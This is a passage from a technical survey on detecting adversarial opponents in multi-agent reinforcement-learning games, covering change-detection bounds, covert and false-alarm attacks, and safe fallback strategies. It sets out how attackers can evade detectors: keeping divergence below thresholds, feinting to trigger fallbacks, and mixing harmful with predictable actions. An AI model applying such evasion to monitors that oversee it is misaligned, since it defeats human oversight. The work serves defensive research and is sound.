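which measures how much evidence an average step supplies. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A score that grows by $D$ per step takes roughly $h/D$ steps to reach the threshold. Setting $h = \log \gamma$ keeps the average time between false alarms at $\gamma$ steps or more, so the delay is about $\log \gamma / D$. Lorden proved in 1971 that no rule does better than this when $\gamma$ is large.

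If the detector allows one false alarm per 10,000 steps, then $h \approx 9.2$, and detecting an attacker whose play diverges from normal by 0.05 nats per step takes about 184 steps. The median game against a normal goalkeeper in Kick and Defend lasted 171.5 steps, so the alarm would typically come after the game was over. Tolerating ten times as many false alarms would shorten the delay only to 138 steps, because the delay depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$. The attacker could double the delay by halving the divergence.

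The threshold of 9.2 is cautious, though, and a defender can do better by tuning it. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study two approximations that are more accurate when the attack is subtle:

$$\text{time to false alarm} \approx \frac{e^h - h - 1}{D}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{h - 1 + e^{-h}}{D}.$$

The first strictly uses $D(p \,\|\, q)$, but the two divergences are usually close for small changes. They prove that, under certain conditions, these become exact as the attacker's play approaches normal play. For the same false-alarm rate and divergence, the threshold falls to about 6.2 and the delay to about 105 steps. The victim can then use the fallback for the last 40% of the game, if the attack began at the first step and the victim is still standing.

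The figures of 184 and 105 steps are rough guides, because both calculations assume that observations are independent draws from one distribution before the attack and from another afterwards. Observations in a game are not independent. In a simulated wrestling match, for example, a robot that is falling now will still be falling a moment later. A detector that ignores this counts the same evidence several times and raises too many false alarms. Conditioning on the past, as in the formula for $\ell_t$, removes the double counting. A version of the $\log \gamma / D$ law then holds for Markov processes that run long enough to settle into a steady pattern, but a game of 170 steps may never settle. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not independent and that deriving the best stopping rule is infeasible, but they use CUSUM because it works well in their tests.

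CUSUM also needs to know $q$, the attacker's behaviour, and an adaptive attacker doesn't publish it. Suppose the defender builds the test for an old attacker $q'$ and then meets a new one, $q$. The score's average change per step, before the floor at zero applies, is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) - D(q \,\|\, q').$$

This value is negative whenever the new attacker's play is closer to normal play than to the old attacker's, and the test then drifts towards "normal" during a real attack. A detector trained on goalkeepers that writhe on the ground could fail this way against an attacker that stays upright.

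The ideal attacker described earlier produces the minimum evidence that an attack must leave. When it wins, the whole game supplies $\log(0.86/0.47) \approx 0.60$ nats of evidence for an attack, and when it loses, the game supplies evidence against one. Even if the test restarts at the worst moment for the attacker, the test's score can't rise above 1.94 in one game, far below a threshold of 6.2. Raising the win rate from 47% to 100% would require only $\log(1/0.47) \approx 0.76$ nats per game. So the statistics don't rule out an attacker that wins every game without any single game causing an alarm. Only a search for such an attacker can show whether the game's rules and the victim's weaknesses allow one.

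An attacker that always wins must give a detector more evidence when the victim rarely loses to normal opponents, as in Go, than when it loses half its games to them. If normal opponents win 1% of games, the minimum is 4.6 nats per game.

### Attackers that know the false-alarm limit

Lorden's formula assumes the attacker's behaviour stays fixed as the defender makes false alarms rarer. Ramtin and colleagues instead consider an attacker who knows $\gamma$ and chooses how far to depart from normal behaviour accordingly. If $\gamma D$ still grows without limit, the delay is about $\log(\gamma D)/D$. If the attacker reduces $D$ in proportion to $1/\gamma$, the delay grows in proportion to $\gamma$. They call such an attacker covert, because the test then takes about as long to detect a real attack as to raise a false alarm. For instance, with $\gamma = 10{,}000$ and $D = 0.0001$, the approximate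 delay is 4,600 steps.

A covert attack may do little damage, so Ramtin and colleagues calculate the total damage before detection by multiplying the delay by the damage per step. They assume that damage per step is $D^\rho$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and show that the total is greatest exactly when $D$ is proportional to $1/\gamma$, in which case it grows as $\gamma^{1-\rho}$. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) finds the same for a signal that drifts continuously, where the most damaging drift shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$.

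The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that $\rho$ is below 1. This assumption is reasonable because a small change in behaviour of size $\varepsilon$ usually produces a gain proportional to $\varepsilon$ and evidence proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which corresponds to $\rho = 1/2$. For example, raising the attacker's win rate from 47% to 57% produces at least 0.02 nats of evidence per game, while raising it from 47% to 86% produces at least 0.33. The smaller improvement gives the attacker about a quarter of the gain with about a seventeenth of the minimum evidence.

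This favours patient attackers, but competitive games often end too soon for them to benefit. With $\rho = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the attack at $D = 0.0001$ does about twice the total damage of the attack at $D = 0.05$, but it takes the equivalent of 27 games of Kick and Defend, so an opponent that plays only one match doesn't have time for it. The slow attack is the greater threat in a poker site's cash games or an automated market, where small losses add up over thousands of rounds.

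### Matching moves and matching sequences

An attacker finds it much easier to imitate normal play one move at a time than over a whole game. Consider a goalkeeper that steps left or right, and normally repeats its last direction 90% of the time. Over a long game it goes left half the time. An attacker that tosses a fair coin at every step also goes left half the time, so a detector that examines moves singly will never notice a difference. A detector that looks at pairs of consecutive moves gains

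$$0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

per step, and reaches a threshold of 9.2 in about 18 steps.

Calling an attacker *in-distribution* means little without saying which measure applies. With four possible moves, an attacker that must match only single-move frequencies has four numbers to get right, and it can save its unusual moves for the moments when they hurt the victim most. Matching the frequencies of ten-move sequences means getting more than a million numbers right, and each one restricts how the attacker can exploit the victim. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) accordingly limits the divergence of whole trajectories rather than single steps.

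Longer sequences are also harder for the defender to check. Nobody can estimate a million frequencies from a few thousand games, so practical detectors use neural networks or other approximations, which will misjudge some sequences. An attacker that trains against the detector can find those sequences.

An attacker may not need to study a detector that ignores the order of the data. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) considers an attacker that is allowed to alter a long sequence of data by a limited amount. In the limit of long sequences, the best attack is to choose at random among the permitted patterns of changes, then choose at random where to make them. This holds for every detector that depends only on how often each value occurs, so keeping such a detector secret doesn't help the defender in that limit.

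### The trade-off between damage and detectability

The bounds so far leave out the dynamics of the game, which determine what an attacker can actually achieve with a given amount of evidence. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, calculate this for Markov decision processes. Their attacker is more intrusive than an adversarial policy. It sits between the victim and the environment, and replaces the victim's chosen action $a$ with another, $\bar{a}$, which the victim can't see. The victim sees only the next state. Earlier work had limited such attacks by requiring $\bar{a}$ to be close to $a$. Russo and Proutiere object that this says little about detection, since a tiny change of action may have a glaring effect and a large one may have none. They limit the average divergence between the next states that the attack produces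 and those the victim expects:

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[ D\big(P^{\text{attack}}(\cdot \mid s, a) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid s, a)\big) \right] \le \varepsilon.$$

The detection delay is then at least about $\log \gamma / I$ for large $\gamma$.

Minimising the victim's reward under this limit is hard because the attack changes both the divergence in each state and how often the system visits that state, and $I$ depends on both. Replacing $I$ with a slightly larger quantity turns the problem into a linear program, which computers solve routinely when the number of states is moderate. The same method can also find the attack with the lowest value of that larger quantity for any target level of damage. A defender can use this to compare policies before deploying them, and prefer one that an attacker can't easily damage while looking normal.

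Russo and Proutiere's main example is a shop that orders stock without knowing future demand. If stock runs low, the manager can't tell whether customers bought more than usual or someone cut the order. Among attacks that cost the shop about the same amount, their optimised attack, which was random, took roughly three times as long to detect as one limited by the size of the change. When they trained a deterministic attack with a penalty for detectability, its long-run information rate was either about 0.56 nats per step or zero. Random attacks, by contrast, can mix bold and cautious actions in any proportion.

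In a competitive game, the normal opponent's variability corresponds to customer demand. If the normal opponent always makes the same move in a given position, a single different move reveals the attacker, but if it varies its play, the attacker can choose the moves that hurt the victim more often than the normal opponent would. The same kind of calculation would work in a small game with one known normal opponent. The robot games have continuous states and many possible normal opponents, so attackers have to search by reinforcement learning.

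Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025), in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks against Correlated Equilibria*, work out the best trade-off exactly for a simpler case. Players repeat a game and follow recommendations from a mediator, such as a navigation service that suggests routes. An attacker corrupts the recommendations to hurt one player, who watches for a change in its own payoffs. If normal play gives payoff $u$ with probability $\pi(u)$, the attack that does the most damage for a given divergence is

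$$\tau_\theta(u) = \frac{\pi(u)\, e^{-\theta u}}{\sum_m \pi(m)\, e^{-\theta m}}.$$

It makes every bad outcome somewhat more common and every good outcome somewhat rarer, and $\theta$ sets the strength of this shift. It produces only outcomes that could also occur normally. The ideal attacker in the wrestling and football games has the same form, with winning and losing as the only payoffs.

Weaker attacks again do more total damage before detection. Kazari and colleagues rule out attacks so weak that they would take forever to detect by requiring an average loss of at least $\epsilon$ per round. In a small test game with a normal average payoff of 6.08, they set $\epsilon = 0.5$ and allowed one false alarm per 50,000 rounds. Their detector needed about 500 rounds to catch the best attack. By then the victim had lost about 250, or 8% of its expected total payoff. This is a respectable result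 for the defender, but the guarantee covers only attacks of the form above. They note that an attacker who knows the detector might do better with a different form of attack.

### Detectors designed for a strategic attacker

Ordinary anomaly detectors look for rare behaviour. Against an attacker that chooses its behaviour, the defender should also consider what each behaviour would gain. Petrova and colleagues model this as a game in which the defender commits to a detector first and the attacker responds as well as it can. Action $f$ earns the attacker $R(f)$ if undetected and nothing otherwise. The detector flags $f$ with probability $c(f)$, and its false-positive rate on normal behaviour must not exceed a limit $\phi$. To hold the attacker's expected gain to $V$, the detector needs $(1 - c(f))\,R(f) \le V$ for every action, and the cheapest way to achieve this is

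$$c(f) = \max\left(1 - \frac{V}{R(f)},\; 0\right).$$

A search by repeated halving then finds the smallest $V$ that keeps false positives within the limit.

Suppose 91% of normal behaviour would be worth at most 2 to an attacker, 7% would be worth 4, and 2% would be worth 8. With $V = 2$, the detector never flags behaviour in the first group, however rare it is. It flags the second group half the time and the third three-quarters of the time, so its false-positive rate is $0.07 \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 0.75 = 5\%$. An attacker's expected gain is 2 from either of the last two groups and at most 2 from anything else, so knowing how the detector works doesn't help it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion in a model that penalizes the defender for false alarms. At equilibrium, the probability of detection never falls as the attacker's reward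 rises, and the defender can achieve these probabilities by choosing at random among simple threshold rules.

The formula fails when the defender can't see the attacker's action directly, as in the Dropbox example. For that case, Petrova and colleagues train a neural network as the detector, repeatedly finding the attacker's best response and adjusting the detector against it. With false positives limited to 5%, they tested it on 20,000 real queries to the internet's address system, which intruders can use to smuggle data out of a network. The attacker's best response was worth 58.75 against their detector, 85.83 against the best of four standard anomaly detectors and 131.00 against the worst. They searched only 30,000 sampled actions to find these values, so a more thorough attacker might do better against any of the detectors. Still, the comparison suggests that a detector can lose much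 of its value when its designers ignore the attacker's aims.

A game-playing victim could use the same principle by reacting most strongly to abnormal play that its main policy handles badly. The defender would have to know where those weaknesses are, and a defender who knew them all could train them away. The model also assumes that a detected attacker earns nothing. In a detect-and-fallback defense the game goes on, and the attacker keeps whatever it can win against the fallback policy. If that is worth $F$, the requirement becomes

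$$(1 - c(f))\,R(f) + c(f)\,F \le V.$$

For actions that earn more than $F$ undetected, no choice of $c(f)$ can push the attacker's gain below $F$, however accurate the detector is.

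## How an opponent can profit from false alarms

In a false-alarm attack, the opponent deliberately triggers the detector so that the defender switches to its weaker fallback policy. The opponent's gain depends on how weak the fallback is and how much the opponent loses while behaving oddly.

### The masking game

The masking experiment that Gleave and colleagues ran in You Shall Not Pass gives a rough idea of the stakes. Restated as the runner's win rates, their figures make a small game in which the runner picks a row and the blocker picks a column:

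| Runner | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 53% | 14% |
| Masked | 22% | 99% |

A runner that always looks can win as little as 14% of games, and one that always wears the mask as little as 22%. The runner can guarantee more wins by choosing between the two at random before each game. If it looks with probability $q$, it wins $22 + 31q$ percent of games against the normal blocker and $99 - 85q$ percent against the adversary. These are equal at $q = 77/116$, or about 66%, where the runner wins about 43% of games against either blocker, the most it can guarantee. The blocker's best mixture uses the adversarial policy in $31/116$ of games, or about 27%. Above that same share, always wearing the mask wins more games than always looking.

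A runner with a detector that always correctly identifies the blocker at the first step would win 53% of games against the normal blocker and 99% against the adversary. A blocker that knew this would play normally, so the runner's guaranteed win rate would be 53%, only ten percentage points higher than with the coin toss.

If the blocker can manipulate the detector, the runner's win rate may drop further. Suppose the blocker writhes on the ground just long enough to trigger the mask, then gets up and plays normally without losing any advantage. The runner's win rate would fall towards 22%. That is better than the 14% of an undefended runner facing the adversary, but 21 points worse than having no detector and tossing a coin to decide whether to use the mask. This estimate combines separate measurements, and nobody has published a test of such a blocker.

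The runner can limit the damage by sometimes ignoring the alarm. If it puts on the mask after a share $x$ of alarms, it wins $14 + 85x$ percent of games against a blocker that writhes throughout and $53 - 31x$ percent against one that feints and recovers with no loss in its win rate. The two rates are equal at $x \approx 0.34$, where the runner again wins 43% of games. When feinting doesn't lower the blocker's win rate, the runner learns nothing from an alarm about how the blocker will play next, so it does no better than by tossing a coin. But it still wins about 53% of games against ordinary blockers that don't set off the alarm, which the coin-tossing runner does not. If the feint lowers the blocker's win rate by ten points whether or not the mask comes on, the runner should mask after about 42% of alarms and can guarantee a win rate of about 50%.

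All these guarantees assume the blocker chooses among behaviours already in the table. They might be lower against a blocker trained to beat the masked runner.

### What a feint costs

A real feint puts the blocker at a disadvantage. The adversarial blocker in You Shall Not Pass never stands up, so a blocker that copied it would then have to get off the ground and catch a runner already heading for the line. Feinting is better than playing normally throughout only if this disadvantage lowers the blocker's win rate by fewer than 31 points, and nobody has measured how much it does.

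The detector that Caulfield Curley and colleagues built for Kick and Defend suggests how long a feint would have to last. With activations as input, it raises an alarm only if its last 35 outputs average below 0.05, so no more than one of them can be near 1 ("normal"). The goalkeeper would therefore have to keep up a thorough feint for at least about 35 steps, a fifth of the median game against a normal goalkeeper. The published adversarial goalkeepers took 80 to 100 steps to set off the alarm, about half of such a game, and by then the kicker may have taken its shot.

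However, the attacker doesn't have to waste those steps. Until the alarm, the victim still sees the contortions that make it fall over. An attacker could open with the original attack, win some games outright, and switch to normal play in the rest once the mask comes on. If it wins a share $w$ of games before the alarm and a share $r$ of the remainder, its overall win rate is

$$w + (1 - w)\,r.$$

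With $w = 10\%$ in You Shall Not Pass, this exceeds the normal blocker's 47% win rate as long as $r$ is above 41%. The normal blocker wins 78% of games against a runner masked from the start, so even a fairly clumsy recovery might keep $r$ above 41%.

An accurate detector helps this attacker. The Galway detector raised the alarm in 92.4% of games against adversarial goalkeepers when it used activations, and a goalkeeper that copied them for long enough could expect to trigger the mask about as often. The detector's low false alarm rates come from games against goalkeepers that had no reason to cause false alarms, so they measure only how often the mask comes on by accident. The rate at which an opponent can trigger it deliberately tends to rise as the detector gets better at recognising attacks.

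A stricter threshold would force the attacker to feint for longer and sacrifice more, but it would also help an attacker that wants to avoid detection. For control systems, *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests changing the threshold randomly each period. A false-alarm attacker would then not know in advance how long to keep up the feint. It might not need to, because a masked runner stops reacting to the blocker's movements, so the blocker could probably tell from the runner's behaviour when the mask had come on.

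### Verdicts that cannot be reversed

The detector's first decision in Kick and Defend is final, so a goalkeeper that triggers the mask with a feint can stop feinting immediately.

An opponent might also try to exploit an early "normal" verdict by turning adversarial after it. In the trials on recorded games, the detector cleared normal goalkeepers after an average of 36% of the game when it used observations and 64% when it used activations. In a game of median length, that leaves the goalkeeper unchecked for about 110 or 60 steps, respectively. It is unclear whether this is long enough to make the kicker fall, and the shot may already have been taken. Every goalkeeper in the training data and the tests followed one policy from start to finish, so the published results don't cover a goalkeeper that turns adversarial late in the game or one that stops being adversarial after the alarm.

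An attacker can use planning methods to choose when to make a late switch. *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Shi, Han and Fu, 2023) studies a player with a secret move. In its example, a football game on a 3-by-5 grid, one player can jump two cells down and the other doesn't know it. The deceiver starts with the strategy its opponent expects and switches once to a strategy that may use the secret move. The opponent notices the switch only after a delay. Shi and colleagues add variables to the game state to track what the opponent has noticed, then compute the best time to switch. They can't predict how the opponent will play between noticing that something is wrong and learning what the secret move is, so they plan for the worst case and obtain a lower bound on the gain from deception. The late attacker in Kick and Defend has an easier problem,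 because the detector will never detect the switch after a "normal" verdict.

To fix this, the victim can keep its detector running and switch in both directions, but the opponent can then change policy too. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), a learning agent had to watch its partner for several episodes to estimate how cooperative it was, and its estimates got worse when the partner changed policy quickly. By the time the agent had adjusted, the partner might have changed again. The agent still earned more on average than it would have by always cooperating, but its partner changed on a fixed schedule and was not trying to exploit the delay. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) tests opponents that also model the agent, but they choose only from policies the agent already knows.

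An attacker could exploit the delay to keep a reversible defense in the wrong mode for much of the game, by writhing while the runner could see and playing normally while the runner was masked (the 14% and 22% cells in the table above). Physical games limit this tactic because a humanoid robot can't keep lying down and getting up without losing time. Changing style is much easier in a card game or an automated market.

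### Switching in the middle of a game

Even a strong fallback can fail if it takes over at the wrong moment. Suppose a runner has 12 steps to cross a river and starts midway between two bridges, either of which takes ten steps to reach and cross. The main policy uses the north bridge, the fallback uses the south bridge, and the opponent can't block either, so each policy wins every game on its own. Now suppose that in every game the opponent does something strange when the runner is three steps along the northern route. This triggers the fallback, which turns the runner round. The runner needs three steps to return and ten more to cross, 16 in all, so it loses every game.

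Masking may have a milder version of this problem. If the kicker is masked from the first step, the stored position of the goalkeeper is at least correct at first. If the mask comes on halfway through, the goalkeeper appears to jump back to its starting place, but the kickers in Kick and Defend have recurrent networks, so their memory still reflects where it really was. Neither normal play nor permanent masking produces this combination. The kickers evidently coped, since they won about 72% of games with the defense, but the goalkeepers in those games kept writhing. If a goalkeeper got up and moved into the path of the ball, the error in its stored position would matter more.

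What the defender needs is a guarantee from the state in which the fallback takes over. Let $v_F(s)$ be the result that the fallback guarantees from state $s$ onwards, whatever the opponent does, and let $S_A$ be the set of states in which the opponent can cause an alarm. After an alarm, the victim can count on

$$\min_{s \in S_A} v_F(s).$$

In the bridge example, $v_F$ is a certain win at the start but a certain loss three steps north, so a good record for the fallback over whole games does not guarantee that switching to it mid-game is safe.

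An ideal fallback plays optimally from every state, including states that its own play would never reach, so $v_F(s)$ equals $v^*(s)$, the best guarantee that any policy can offer from $s$. Switching to this fallback can't reduce the victim's guarantee, even if the victim is already in a bad position, because the main policy guarantees at most $v^*(s)$. Masking doesn't provide this assurance. In You Shall Not Pass, its guarantee is at most 22% from the start of the game and unknown from any other state.

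### Safe strategies in repeated games

Researchers in game theory and multi-agent learning have designed several players that combine an ambitious strategy with a safe one, and have proved limits on what an opponent can gain against them. Most of the proofs concern repeated matrix games, in which both players choose a move, receive their payoffs and start again from the same situation. Because a round can't leave either player in a worse position for the next one, nothing like the bridge problem can occur. The players also know the payoffs, so they can compute a safe strategy in advance.

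A safe strategy is not enough if the player abandons it too readily. Conitzer and Sandholm's *AWESOME* ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium") describes a player that divides the game into blocks of rounds. In the first block it uses an equilibrium strategy computed beforehand. If the opponent's move frequencies then look too different from equilibrium, it picks one move at random and repeats it throughout the second block. From the third block on, it plays the best response to the opponent's previous block whenever this is clearly better than its current move. If either player's frequencies change too much from one block to the next, it discards its history and restarts at equilibrium. The blocks get longer and the tests stricter until the next restart.

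Conitzer and Sandholm prove that their learning algorithm, AWESOME, learns a best response to any opponents that eventually settle on fixed strategies, and that copies of AWESOME playing each other converge to an equilibrium. Their proofs don't cover an opponent that keeps changing strategy on purpose, and such an opponent could exploit the rules in their pseudocode. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays rock throughout the first block, which breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy. In the second block AWESOME repeats a single move, so the opponent sees it once and beats it in every remaining round. In the third block AWESOME either keeps that move or plays the best response to the opponent's last block, and an opponent that knows the rule can predict which and win again. AWESOME then restarts and the cycle repeats. No opponent can exploit the equilibrium strategy, but AWESOME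 plays it in at most one block out of three.

A player can avoid this by monitoring its own results instead of the opponent's style. In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham's player first chooses a strategy during a trial period. After that, it checks whether its average payoff has fallen more than a small margin below its security value, the highest payoff it can guarantee itself. If so, it plays the maximin strategy, which guarantees that value, for a set number of rounds before checking again. An opponent can trigger this switch only by doing well, not by behaving strangely, and gains little once the maximin strategy is in use.

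Their theorem states that, against any opponent, the average payoff is at least the security value minus $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, once the number of rounds exceeds a bound proportional to

$$\left(\frac{b}{\epsilon}\right)^3 \frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $b$ is the largest difference between payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs from −1 to 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this expression is 160,000, and the bound is some constant multiple of it. Powers and Shoham ran their own tests for 200,000 rounds. The theorem is reassuring for a trading program but has little to offer a robot that plays one match.

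### Limiting the risk without an alarm

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, replace the switch with an adjustable limit on risk. They call a strategy $\varepsilon$-safe if its expected payoff is at least $r^* - \varepsilon$ whatever the opponent does, where $r^*$ is the security value of the game. In each round, their player asks its model of the opponent for the best strategy among those that are $\varepsilon$-safe. It then updates the limit:

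$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + f(t+1) + V(\pi_t, a_t) - r^*.$$

$V(\pi_t, a_t)$ is the expected payoff of the strategy just played against the opponent's actual move. The limit rises when this payoff is above the security value and falls when it is below. The term $f(t) = \beta/t$ adds a smaller amount to the limit each round, where $\beta$ is the gap between the security value and the worst possible payoff.

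In rock-paper-scissors $\beta = 1$, so the player starts with a limit of $\varepsilon = 1$ and can follow its model completely. Suppose the model recommends rock and the opponent plays paper. The limit becomes $1 + 1/2 - 1 = 0.5$. If the model recommends rock again, the player can choose rock at most 75% of the time and scissors otherwise, because a larger share of rock could lose more than 0.5 on average. If the opponent plays paper again, the limit falls to $1/3$ and the maximum share of rock falls to $2/3$.

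The player never risks more than its current limit, so its total expected shortfall can't exceed the allowances it has received. Over 1,000 rounds these add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000} \frac{1}{t} \approx 7.5.$$

An opponent that misleads the model with feints gains at most 7.5 points in expectation, or less than 0.01 per round, whatever sequence of feints it uses. The defender's average shortfall per round tends to zero as the match gets longer.

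McCracken and Bowling tested the method with 24 programs from an international rock-paper-scissors competition. Each program in turn supplied the opponent model and played 1,000 rounds against every other entrant in each of 50 tournaments. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher with the safety rule, and none scored significantly lower. The weakest program's total rose from −19,674 to 101. RussRocker4, a mid-table program, lost to the champion by 519 points per match without the rule and by 14 with it. The 14-point loss is above the 7.5-point limit, but the limit applies to expected payoffs, so luck can push a result past it. With the rule, RussRocker4 still beat the weakest program by 992 points.

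The safety rule sometimes reduced winnings. One program's average against the weakest entrant fell from 803 to 279. The competition is a better test than a fixed attacker because many entrants model their opponents and adjust during the match. But their programmers wrote them before the safety rule existed, so the evidence about opponents that know the rule comes from the proof.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) addresses the same problem of exploiting an opponent without giving up the security of equilibrium play. A separate 2023 paper with the same main title relaxes the requirement for an equilibrium, letting a player start from any strategy whose worst-case result is known and exploit opponents while keeping a known lower bound on the result. This matters in games with more than two players, where it is often unclear which strategy should count as optimal.

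### A permanent switch that does little harm

The mask is dangerous partly because the victim can't remove it, but a permanent switch can be safe if the fallback keeps learning. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) gives an example. Its method is meant to help independently designed agents cooperate, but it also works in zero-sum games. The agent starts with an agreed equilibrium strategy and tracks its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single move. When regret passes a threshold, the agent switches permanently to multiplicative weights, a learning rule that gradually shifts probability towards moves that would have earned more.

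Take a zero-sum game with three moves and payoffs between 0 and 1, played for 10,000 rounds. If the designers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm between two agents that both follow the agreement, the threshold is $\sqrt{2 \times 10{,}000 \times \ln 40}$, or about 272. The regret of multiplicative weights is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000}{2} \ln 3} \approx 74,$$

whatever the opponent does.

In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 0, 0.5 and 1, an opponent can trigger the switch by always playing rock. The agent's equilibrium strategy averages 0.5 per round while paper would earn 1, so its regret reaches 272, enough to trigger the switch, after about 540 rounds. The opponent has gained nothing by then, because the equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game against every move. After the switch, the agent's total shortfall can't exceed 74 points in expectation, less than 1% of the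 10,000 at stake. Unlike the mask, which makes the kicker ignore its opponent, a false alarm here makes the agent adapt to its opponent.

### Games with positions

McCracken and Bowling's guarantee is harder to extend to football, wrestling and Go because every move changes the position. They note that it no longer holds once actions affect more than the immediate reward. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to payoffs already received, and a player can fall into a lost position before receiving any.

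*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* covers games with changing states and a finite number of stages. Its method keeps the expected payoff above the minimax payoff with high probability by maintaining a set of strategies likely to contain the opponent's real one. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (2022) recomputes the player's strategy during the game to exploit the opponent, with a proven upper bound on how exploitable the new strategy can be. This is close to what a mid-game switch needs, but the method relies on searching ahead through the game. No comparable method has given a worst-case guarantee for the humanoid robots in MuJoCo.

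A defender who can't meet the strict standard can aim for a weaker one. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) observes that practical strategies in large games are exploitable anyway, because finding an equilibrium takes too much computation. It proposes "adaptation safety", which requires only that adapting to the opponent not make the player more exploitable. In You Shall Not Pass, a defense meets this standard if no opponent can beat the defended runner more often than the best attacker beats the undefended one. The known attacker wins 86% of games against the undefended runner, while a feint that carried no penalty, followed by normal play, would win 78% against the defended one. Masking meets the standard on these figures, but only because nobody has trained an attacker against the masked runner.

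Maximin fallbacks have another drawback outside zero-sum games, where an opponent usually gains more by doing something other than hurting the victim. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) describes maximin play as exceedingly conservative and proposes a compromise in which the designer specifies the probability that opponents behave rationally and allows them to behave arbitrarily the rest of the time. A self-driving car whose fallback treated every oddly behaved pedestrian as an enemy would be safe but might never get through a busy crossing.

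### Experiments with provoked alarms

There appears to be no published experiment in which an attacker learns to trigger a fallback policy in a competitive game and then exploits it. Alon and colleagues concede that their cautious policy is another pattern a more sophisticated opponent could manipulate, but they argue that it still restricts what the opponent can do. That argument is plausible for their maximin fallback, but it doesn't carry over to masking.

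The closest evidence comes from computer security. *RADAMS* (2021) models attackers who set off alerts to exhaust the people who read them. An intruder might repeatedly enter wrong passwords for a database as a feint while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. Such feints take little effort because they only have to trigger an alert.

*Two Can Play That Game* (2018) simulated a system that assigns staff to inspect security alerts, and an attacker that sent extra alerts to build up a backlog. Even with a daily limit on its activity, the attacker drew a disproportionate response from the defender, whose reserve resources ran out towards the end of the period. The backlog was in the most serious category 12% of the time. After the researchers retrained the defender on episodes that included the attack, it let the backlog grow larger before reacting. This attacker profited by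 using up the defender's resources, whereas a false-alarm attacker in a game would profit because the alarm makes the defender switch to a weaker policy.

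## Experiments with attackers trained against a detector

There appears to be no published test of a detector-aware attacker against a complete detect-and-fallback defense in a competitive game. Some of the closest experiments instead give the attacker control of one of the victim's teammates, and others let it tamper with what the victim sees. The best evidence from competitive play comes from Go, where researchers trained an attacker against a program with a hand-written guard, which is much simpler than a detector.

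### A saboteur in the team

*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) studies teams of trained agents in which an attacker takes control of one member. The other members keep their usual policies and try to recognise the compromised member from its actions.

Each of them runs its own detector. A recurrent network, trained on 20,000 normal games, reads what that member observes and predicts the probability $p_t(a)$ of each action the suspect might take next. The detector then scores the actual action $a_t$:

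$$z_t = \log \frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}.$$

The most likely action scores 0 and less likely ones score below 0. Dividing by the highest probability keeps scores close to 0 when the network is unsure, since the actions then have similar probabilities. The normality score $c_t$ is the average of $z$ over the last $w$ steps, or over the whole game so far. The detector raises an alarm as soon as $c_t$ falls below a threshold $\beta$.

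Because the score is an average, a saboteur can offset harmful actions with predictable ones. Suppose the network predicts probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for four actions at every step, so that a normal teammate averages −0.58. If the most damaging action is one of the two least likely, a saboteur can take it 32% of the time, about three times as often as a normal teammate, and still average −0.58 by playing the most likely action otherwise.

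To find out how much damage such an attacker could do, Kazari and colleagues gave it access to the predicted probabilities and the thresholds. It tries to minimise the team's reward $R_t$ without letting its expected normality score fall below any teammate's threshold:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1}(-R_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c^i_t] \ge \beta_i \ \text{ for every step } t \text{ and teammate } i.$$

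This problem is intractable because the limit applies to a moving average at every step. The researchers therefore replace it with a limit on one discounted total per teammate:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} z^i_t\Big] \ge \frac{\beta_i}{1-\gamma}.$$

They prove that any attack within the original limit is also within this one. An exact solution to the easier problem would therefore give the defender an upper bound on the damage from any attack within the original limit. Training finds only an approximate solution, so the damage measured in an experiment is not an upper bound. The limit also applies to averages over many games, while the detector reacts whenever the score falls below the threshold, so an attacker that respects the limit can still cause an alarm in a particular game.

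The final step replaces the limit with a penalty, so that the attacker can train by ordinary reinforcement learning on a combined reward:

$$r_t = -R_t + \sum_i \lambda_i z^i_t.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ sets how much damage the attacker should give up to look more normal to teammate $i$. The full method adjusts these weights during training, raising them when the attacker exceeds the limit and lowering them when it stays within it. For the experiments, Kazari and colleagues trained several attackers with different fixed weights, each for 20,000 games. With every weight at zero, the attacker ignores the detector and does as much damage as it can.

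### Damage and detection in four team games

Two of the four test games were StarCraft II battles against the built-in AI, one with 5 units a side and one with 10. The other two were Tag, in which three predators hunt one prey, and Level-Based Foraging, in which five agents collect four food items on an 8-by-8 grid.

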